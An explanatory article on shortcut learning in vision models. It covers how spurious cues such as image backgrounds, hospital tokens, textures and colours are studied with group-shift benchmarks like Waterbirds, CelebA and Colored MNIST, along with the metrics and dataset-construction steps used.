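# Testing vision models for shortcuts: training on a cue and evaluating where the cue breaks

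## Shortcuts, cues and why an ordinary test misses them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns its decision rule from labelled pictures, as an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on pictures they held back, which normally come from the same collection. A high score shows that the network has found something in the images that goes with the label, but not what it has found. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's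 rate of pneumonia.

Researchers look for this kind of failure by training a model on images where such a giveaway nearly always accompanies the right answer, then scoring the model on images where the giveaway does not.

### Birds and their backgrounds

The standard example is classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this task by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water scenes. Properties that define the label for the task, such as a duck's bill, plumage and outline, are *core features*. Most of the ducks also appear in front of water, which is a *cue*, an image property that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A texture, a marker left by a technician or the object's position in the frame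 can also be a cue. Papers usually write Y for the label and A for the cue, so here Y is landbird or waterbird and A is land or water.

A *spurious correlation* is an association between Y and A that holds in the training data and can fail elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned that uses the cue in place of the core features. A dataset may contain a strong spurious correlation that a particular model does not use, so one has to test the model as well as inspect the data.

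Papers use these terms loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the vocabulary, distinguishes between data and model much as above. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for such tests, calls a correlated feature spurious only when the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. Other papers use "confounder" or "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that appeared to understand human language but was following its questioners' facial expressions.

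With two labels and two cue values there are four *groups*, each containing the images that share one label and one cue value. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the *aligned* groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *conflicting* groups, which papers also call counterfactual, minority or bias-conflicting. The share of training images in which cue and label agree is the *correlation strength*, ρ. With balanced classes and two cue values, ρ = 0.5 means the background carries no information about the label.

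### What the background alone can score

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of each class, with ρ = 0.95. It contains 475 landbirds on land and 475 waterbirds on water, but only 25 landbirds on water and 25 waterbirds on land. This value of ρ is realistic, since *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of each bird class in the Waterbirds training data appears on its matching background.

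Suppose one rule labels an image "waterbird" whenever it shows water, regardless of the bird. It gets every aligned image right and every conflicting image wrong, so its accuracy on any test set is the share of aligned images in that set. Suppose a second rule uses only the bird's shape, which is hard enough to make out that the rule is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| Test set | Aligned images | Background-only rule | Shape-only rule |
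|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training set | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced over the four groups | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Conflicting groups only | 0% | 0% | 90% |

On the ordinary test (first row), the background-only rule scores five points higher than the alternative. A developer choosing between the two on held-out accuracy would therefore pick the background-only rule, even though it cannot distinguish a duck from a sparrow. On the balanced set, its accuracy is no better than chance.

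The general formula shows why the ordinary test is so insensitive. If a model scores *a* on aligned images and *c* on conflicting ones, and a fraction *r* of the test set is aligned, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,c.$$

At r = 0.95, conflicting images count for 5% of the overall score. A model that classifies every aligned image correctly and every conflicting image incorrectly therefore still scores 95%. A developer could easily attribute the missing five points to hard photographs or a few bad labels.

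Trained networks rarely rely on the background alone, but they show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. It averaged 97.3% on the ordinary test but only 60.0% on its worst group. The background-only rule would have misclassified one training image in twenty. A large network can classify those exceptions correctly too, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that it may do so by memorising them individually instead of learning the core features well, in which case training accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut either.

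### Several rules, one score

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three give the right answer on the training images and on new images with the same layout, so neither set can distinguish the intended rule, shape, from the other two. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

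Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model gets its training images right but fails on new images from the same source, so the ordinary test catches it. A model with a shortcut passes that test because the cue still accompanies the label in the new images, and it fails when the two no longer occur together.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations that can produce a shortcut. In one, the cue carries information that the rest of the image lacks. The paper's example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink recorded a doctor's opinion, which may have rested on evidence outside the photograph, so the most accurate possible model for that dataset has to use it. The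 intended rule would score lower on the ordinary test, as the shape-only rule does in the table.

In other cases the core features would be enough, and models with and without the shortcut reach the same held-out score. Training then produces one or the other more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and they found it in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that differed only in an incidental choice, such as the random seed (the number that sets the network's starting point), had equivalent ordinary scores but behaved differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses. A clean result for one trained network therefore may not hold for the next one trained with the same code.

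It is less clear why models so often learn the shortcut. One common explanation is that they are biased towards simple features: blue in the lower half of an image is easier to learn than the shape of a bill, and *standard training*, which minimises average loss over the training set, does not favour the harder feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models can learn shortcuts even when the cue is not inherently easier, and tend to do so when the core features are noisier than the cue.

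### What "non-causal" means here

Papers in this field describe cues as non-causal, a term from statistics. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains that a spurious correlation in statistics is one that does not imply causation, because it is a coincidence or because an outside variable produces it. For the purposes of the test, non-causal means that changing the cue would not change the correct label. For example, a mallard in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.

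Birds and water are still causally related in nature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes how a bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird. Habitat and label are therefore correlated because the bird is their common cause, and careful sampling from nature would not remove the association. Other correlations come only from how the data were gathered. If one photographer signs every picture and happens to photograph only waterbirds, the signature predicts the label only in that dataset.

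Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the matching requirement on a model. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been had the cue taken the value z, with all else fixed. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all cue values z and z′. The equation concerns the model's prediction. The claim that makes the water a cue in the first place concerns the *correct* label, and it is easy to run the two together. Somebody has to decide that the correct label stays put before a change in the prediction can count as an error.

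That decision is a judgement about the task, and the pixels do not contain it. If the job were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the duck would be the cue. Veitch and colleagues call the decision a "problem-specific judgement" for the analyst to make. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers to see on what grounds researchers call a correlation spurious. Only 12 used a causal definition. The most common ground, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data; 104 papers said that it was not relevant to the task. (A paper could give more than one.)

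Bell and Wang reasonably object that authors who use the generalisation argument rarely say which new data they mean. Every correlation fails on some conceivable dataset, so failure to generalise would, on its own, rule out every correlation. A test that names one cue and breaks only that cue's association at least makes its assumption explicit.

One can also object that context is good evidence, and this seems right as far as it goes. A birdwatcher who glimpses a distant shape on a lake is right to think of ducks, and *Spawrious* concedes that humans use context and that a spurious feature need not do harm. The paper calls a feature "harmful" only if it is enough by itself to trigger the prediction, even when the image contains no object of that class. Failing the test shows that a model does not do the task as its designers defined it. Whether that matters depends on how often the model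 will be shown ducks on dry land and how serious a mistake would be.

### Two forms of the test

The *group-shift test* trains a model at a high ρ and scores each group separately on data that break the association between cue and label. The *edited-pair test* compares a trained model's output on an image with its output on a copy in which only the cue has changed.

The background-only rule fails both forms of the test completely. It scores 100% on the aligned groups and 0% on the conflicting ones, and its answer changes every time someone swaps the water for land. Real models fall somewhere between complete failure and a clean pass, and the two forms can place the same model at different points in that range.

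### From whole images to pixels

A classifier gives one answer per image, while *semantic segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats it as pixel-level classification. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) builds a segmentation version of the bird task, in which each pixel is background, landbird or waterbird. The correct answer is a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the bird and what kind of bird it is.

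Plain accuracy works badly here. If the bird covers 100 pixels out of 10,000, a model that labels the whole picture "background" is 99% accurate and has found nothing. Researchers therefore measure overlap. For a given class, true positives (TP) are the pixels that both the model and the correct mask assign to the class, false positives (FP) are those that only the model assigns to it, and false negatives (FN) those that only the correct mask does. *Intersection over union*, or IoU, also known as the Jaccard index, is

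$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

The *Dice* coefficient, the usual choice in medical imaging, is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two regions, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) defines it. In the same terms,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

IoU and Dice both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the model finds 80 of a bird's 100 pixels and marks no others as bird. Then TP = 80, FP = 0 and FN = 20, so IoU is 80/100 = 0.80 and Dice is 160/180 ≈ 0.89. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives the conversion Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which also yields 0.89. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so a Dice of 0.89 in one paper is no better than an IoU of 0.80 in another.

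For a task with several classes, researchers usually report the mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the class scores. They must also choose whether to pool pixels over the whole dataset before dividing or to compute a score for each image and then average, a choice that *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) examines in detail. The choice can change the result a great deal. If a model finds 900 of a bird's 1,000 pixels in one photograph and 10 of another bird's 100 pixels in a second, with no false positives in either, the pooled IoU is 910/1,100, or about 0.83, while the average over the two images is 0.50.

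The model can also mislabel a bird pixel in two ways. Labeling a waterbird pixel "background" adds a false negative for the waterbird class. Labeling it "landbird" adds the same false negative, plus a false positive for the landbird class.

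## How the test came into use for image classifiers

Researchers in object recognition used to judge a method by its score on the held-out part of a single benchmark. In 2011, Torralba and Efros pointed out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that almost nobody trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. Models should have done well on such a test if the datasets represented the visual world as well as their creators hoped, especially since most of the pictures came from the internet.

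Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve popular datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 training images from each. It identified the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this was unsurprising because one collection had mostly street scenes and another mostly single objects. But when they cropped out only the cars from five of the datasets, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

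They then trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain a car above those that don't. It averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The score of the classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while that of the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

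Scores on other datasets also depend on how hard the images are. Classifiers trained on ImageNet to find people did better on other datasets (33.9%) than on ImageNet's own test images (20.7%), largely because two of the other datasets were easy. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut without its score dropping on other datasets, and a drop doesn't directly measure that reliance.

One passage in the paper comes close to the later test. Torralba and Efros asked how to ensure that a boat classifier relies on the boat and not the water when all the boats in the data are on water. They proposed including many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, which later papers would call a conflicting group. They did not try this, because checking whether such a set is sufficient would take huge amounts of labelled data.

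### Twenty fixed cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with photographs of cows. A commercial tagging service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". A few photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers looked for data in which they could change the surroundings and keep most other things the same.

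Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph whatever sets off a heat or motion sensor. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. The researchers trained on images from ten cameras, kept one camera for validation and tested on the other nine. To measure performance at familiar locations, they trained on pictures the ten cameras took on even-numbered days and also tested on pictures the same cameras took on odd-numbered days. Alternating the days kept seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife from creating a second difference between training and test images.

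The classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new ones. The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so that probably did not explain the gap. Training on more images from the same cameras did not close the gap. With images cropped to the animal, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% using a quarter of the training images per location, 83.0% using half and 83.4% using all of them.

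Cropping gives some idea of how much the background mattered. It cut the error to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Some of the remaining gap may come from lighting, the type of camera or the bits of background left inside the crop. The experiment can't separate these because a new location changes them all together.

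The same problem grows as the shift gets larger. Beery, Morris and Perona (2019), in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, observed that most earlier systems for camera traps had used the same cameras for training and testing. Their challenge took its test images from Idaho, where a simple baseline reached only 27.6% accuracy. But Idaho also has moose, elk and wolves, which appeared in none of the training cameras' pictures. The baseline's only training images of those species were photographs taken by the public, so its score reflects the change in species as well as location.

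### From one hospital to another

Medical researchers encountered the same problem at about the same time. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on X-rays from the first two sources and kept those from Indiana for testing. This model is the pneumonia detector from the previous section, which picked up on the hospital where an X-ray was taken.

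The researchers scored the network by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pneumonia case above a randomly chosen scan without pneumonia. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

The higher figure exceeded the network's score on either hospital's scans alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so ranking a Mount Sinai scan above an NIH scan is usually right. A model that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. The network may therefore have detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana's scans as in Mount Sinai's, but it could not improve its Indiana score by identifying which hospital a scan came from.

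Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by creating the imbalance themselves. They drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
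| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals. In the last row, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

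The decline in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the last cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. But unlike with the camera traps, the researchers chose how strongly the cue predicted the label and changed little else, so they could attribute differences between the models to that association.

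The researchers could not remove the cue from an image, however. A metal token in the corner often revealed the hospital, but so did much of the rest of the scan. When they divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) constructed the test images instead. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual design for image classifiers. Many researchers thought that a CNN combines edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and then parts into the shape of a whole object. Other findings suggested that surface texture mattered more. CNNs could still recognise images with scrambled overall shapes but intact textures, and they did badly on line drawings.

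Line drawings are weak evidence, though, since a network might fail on them simply because they look nothing like the photographs it trained on. The researchers therefore made images that still looked like natural pictures but whose shape and texture matched different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The four networks under test had classified all the source pictures correctly, so an answer of "elephant" did not mean that the network was unable to recognise cats.

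Human observers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right answer. Among responses that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

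This result shows which cue the network follows when two disagree, but not why. To find out, the researchers repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on those pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came largely from the data.

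They also showed that a network could do well on the ordinary test with little information about shape. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, put the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures instead, it did so for 10.0%.

### Colored MNIST

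Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, controlled the association in both the training and the test data. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, and turned it into a task with two labels and two colours:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
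3. Choose the colour that matches the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then switch to the other colour with probability p.

The two training sets have p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and the test set has p = 0.9. The colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first training set, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test set. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three sets.

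| Rule or model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (expected) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only (expected) | 75% | 75% |
| Network, standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The 85% assumes training sets of equal size. It is also the best accuracy any rule can reach on new images with the training mix, even a rule that uses both the colour and the digit. The colour is right and the digit wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, and the reverse happens with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. When the two point to different labels, the colour is therefore correct about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows it. The network's 87.4% on the training images is slightly higher than 85%, presumably because it memorised some of the flipped labels.

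The noise in step 2 makes the task hard because the colour then carries information about the label that the digit lacks, like the surgical ink around the skin lesions in the previous section. Without the noise, a network could get every label right by shape alone. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for the digit's label and one for the colour. Standard training still gives the wrong answer 90% of the time once the colours are reversed, so the failure follows from the probabilities and doesn't depend on using images.

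The researchers learn more by reversing the association than they would by randomising the test colours. With random colours, a model that followed the colour would score 50%, but so would a model that had learned nothing. With reversed colours, a model that had learned nothing would still score 50%, while one that followed the colour would score 10%. A score of 17.1% is hard to explain unless the network relied on the colour. If it got all the aligned test images right, it got only about 8% of the conflicting ones right.

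Arjovsky and colleagues gave the task two training sets because they built it to try out a remedy. Their method trains a model to rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in both sets, and colour's relation to the label differs between them. The method raised test accuracy to 66.9%. They also criticised the habit of shuffling all available data before splitting it into training and test sets. The original handwriting samples came from different writers under different conditions, and shuffling discards the evidence about which patterns hold across those conditions.

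### The name "shortcut learning"

By 2020, researchers had described similar failures under names including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. In a paper that year on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were symptoms of one problem. They compared it to a case from animal psychology, in which rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for the smell, they could no longer tell the colours apart.

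The paper sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. A shortcut and the intended rule give different labels only on images that differ systematically from those in the training set.

Evaluators therefore need test images on which the rules they want to compare give different answers. In the stars-and-moons example, moving the objects exposed the location rule but would have missed a network that counts white pixels. Randomising the objects' size would catch that network, so a single unusual test set can't rule out every shortcut.

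Geirhos and colleagues also warned against expecting larger datasets to solve the problem. Cows usually stand on grass, so most additional photographs of cows would also show grass. However, a network's design can rule out some shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons, because it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears.

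### Two labels and two cue values

The earlier experiments each had a limitation. The camera-trap and hospital studies showed realistic failures, but many things changed at once between training and testing. The texture-shape images separated texture from shape, but the networks had been trained on ImageNet, where nobody had controlled how strongly texture predicted the category. Colored MNIST controlled everything, but its images were artificially coloured digits and some of its labels were deliberately wrong.

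The design that became standard applies Colored MNIST's two labels and two cue values to photographs, as in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the cue. It also reports accuracy for each of the four groups, whereas Colored MNIST reported one figure for the whole test set. Two labels and two cue values are the fewest that allow a cue to agree or disagree with a label, and the results are easy to interpret because anyone can work out in advance what a model that used only the cue would score in each group. Meanwhile, other researchers put objects on new backgrounds to see whether a trained model's prediction changed.

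The arrangement is still in use. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared methods for correcting models that rely on a cue. They gave each image a class label and a second label, 0 or 1, for the cue. For an artefact such as a watermark, the second label records whether it is present, while for a property such as background colour, which value gets 0 and which gets 1 is arbitrary.

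Delzer and Bender used harder conditions than most earlier studies. They had little data and a very strong correlation, and they kept the correlation in the validation images, which developers use to choose between models. Earlier papers had often validated on sets with plenty of conflicting images, which a hospital with a few hundred biased scans would not have. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models became unreliable with so few conflicting images. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, also from 2026, applies the two-by-two design to segmentation.

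Other recent work also controls the correlation but allows more than two values. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used JPEG compression settings as the cue. These settings leave traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. The researchers defined 22 combinations of settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet category. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. Because 1,000 categories and 22 settings make 22,000 groups, too many to report individually, they compared overall accuracy on two kinds of test set.

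As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images that the researchers had recompressed in the same way as the training set, but fell on the original test images. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as those left by resizing and by the make of camera.

The drop in accuracy on the original images appeared only when the correlation was strong. At low correlations, Stojnić and colleagues saw no noticeable loss compared with no correlation. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured the existing association between compression settings and categories in ImageNet at 0.047. In their constructed training sets, the same measure roughly equals the probability that a picture received its category's setting, so it is about 0.8 when 80% of pictures did.

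## Building training and test sets in which cue and label come apart

Photographs seldom come in the proportions that a group-shift test needs, so researchers have to assemble both the training set and the test set. The work takes five steps, although some of the datasets below leave out the fourth:

1. Name the cue and say why the correct label should not depend on it.
2. Obtain a cue label for every image, in addition to its class label, and check those labels for errors.
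3. Choose the correlation strength ρ and assemble the training set accordingly.
4. Assemble a second training set of the same size with ρ = 0.5, as a reference.
5. Hold out validation and test images that include every group.

### Naming the cue and labelling it

Whether the label should depend on the cue is a judgement about the task, but a cue must also be practical to use. The builder has to be able to vary it without changing the object, which is easy with a bird's background. *Spawrious* mentions a harder case from ImageNet, where hard discs tend to appear with a printed sticker. The sticker is part of the disc, so changing the scene doesn't remove it.

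The model must also be able to detect the cue. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes a control dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with region as the cue. A simple classifier using features from a pretrained network identified the region no better than chance. Passing a group-shift test on this cue would be weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, since the model probably could not have used the cue anyway.

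Someone who makes images by pasting birds onto backgrounds knows every cue label. With ordinary photographs, people have to label the cue or rely on tags that annotators added for another purpose, and even a small error rate can distort the measured accuracy substantially. Suppose a test set has 1,900 aligned and 100 conflicting images, and 5% of the cue labels are wrong at random. Then 95 aligned images move into the conflicting group and 5 conflicting images leave it, so half of the group's 190 images are actually aligned. A model that scores 95% on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones would appear to score 77.5% on the conflicting group.

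With 1,000 images of each kind, the same error rate would raise the apparent score only from 60% to about 62%, so label errors matter most in datasets that keep the groups in their natural proportions. The rarest group is the quickest to check by eye.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs that comes with species names and a mask for each bird. They labeled seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They used the masks to cut out the birds and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. The water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching kind of background.

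They kept CUB's own division into training and test photographs and moved a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each class on land and half on water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
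| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

If the test set had kept the training proportions, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would have been on land. Sagawa and colleagues also balanced the validation set so that they had a stable way to choose settings for the methods they were comparing. Developers normally use a random part of the training data for validation instead.

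The balance holds only within each class. The training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the class sizes alone favour predicting "landbird", whatever the background. The imbalance also makes a land background more predictive of the label than a water background. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of the training images with a land background, while waterbirds appear in 85.2% of those with a water background. Both figures would be 95% if the classes were the same size.

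A waterbird on land belongs to the rarer class and the smallest group, and it appears on the more misleading background. If a model does worst on this group, the background may be only part of the reason. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water helps because the class stays the same, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the background. A general bias towards "landbird" may cause few errors on water, where the background supports the right answer, and many more on land.

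*Spawrious* cites earlier work in which just balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. Anyone building a new dataset can avoid confusing the effect of class imbalance with the effect of the cue by using equal numbers of each class.

### CelebA

For CelebA, the set of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues took both the label (blond or not) and the cue (male or not) from annotations that came with the photographs. They kept the official split:

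| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

CelebA's training set is 34 times the size of Waterbirds', but its test set has only 180 blond men, the rare group on which standard models do badly. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues could paste as many waterbirds onto land backgrounds as they had cut-outs, but they had no way to produce more photographs of blond men for CelebA. A researcher can balance the CelebA test set by discarding images from the other groups, but this does not make the score for blond men more precise.

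CelebA also shows that ρ can be a poor summary. In its training set, 94% of the blond people are women. Yet if blond women and non-blond men count as the aligned groups, they make up 89,754 of the 162,770 images, so ρ is only 0.55, which looks like almost no association. The value is low because non-blond people make up 85% of the dataset and are split almost evenly between women and men.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, use a measure that allows for unequal cue frequencies. For a class y and a cue value a, it is

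$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)},$$

where P(a) is the share of all images with that cue value and P(a | y) is the share within the class. A value of 1 means that the cue value is no more common in the class than elsewhere. Groups with values above 1 are aligned and groups with values below 1 are conflicting. The *bias level* of the dataset is the largest value over all groups.

In Waterbirds, water appears behind 95.0% of waterbirds but only 25.9% of all birds, so the bias level, the ratio of these two figures, is about 3.7. If the classes were equal in size and 95% of each matched its background, it would be 1.9. In CelebA the bias level is about 1.6, which comes from the pairing of blond hair with women. Because the bias level is the largest such ratio, it gives little information about the rare group, so papers should also report the number of images in each of the four combinations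 of label and cue.

### Choosing the correlation strength

At ρ = 1, the training set has no images in which the cue and label conflict. Several rules therefore fit it equally well, and the test shows which one the model learned, as in the stars and moons example. At ρ = 0.95, the training set includes some conflicting images, so the test shows whether the model relies on the shortcut despite some evidence against it.

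Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, measured how much the choice matters on photographs of cats and dogs. Their aligned groups were indoor cats and outdoor dogs. They kept the training set at 1,700 images, varied the share of conflicting images and tested every model on the same 576 images, balanced between aligned and conflicting. These are the results for standard training, where worst-group accuracy means accuracy on the group on which the model does worst:

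| ρ | Conflicting training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 204 | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.94 | 102 | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 0.99 | 17 | 75.9% | 56.2% |

Reducing the number of conflicting images from 204 to 102 made little difference, but reducing it to 17 lowered performance by another 14 points. A researcher who had tried only the first two values might have concluded that the strength of the correlation hardly matters, so training at several values is worthwhile.

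A given ρ also has different effects on different datasets. Bell and colleagues argue that three things determine how much trouble a spurious correlation causes: its strength, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how hard the core features are to learn. To capture all three, they train one network in the standard way and another that gives images from small groups more weight. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

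$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{standard network})}.$$

When K is near zero, reweighting does not help, so the correlation is probably not the main source of difficulty. On Waterbirds, K rose as Bell and colleagues increased ρ. But even with the proportions in the training set unchanged, K also rose when they added noise to the birds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

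K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. It was also 1.32 for Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds, so the Waterbirds result does not depend on anything specific to water. However, computing K requires cue labels, and K became less reliable when Bell and colleagues introduced errors into some of them.

### The balanced reference set

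A model that doesn't use the cue can still do worse on conflicting images. For example, a brown duck may be harder to see against a forest than against a lake, and cats outdoors may be further from the camera. The reference set measures this effect. Achara and colleagues train one model at ρ = 0.95 and another at ρ = 0.5, using the same number of images for each, and score both on the same balanced test set.

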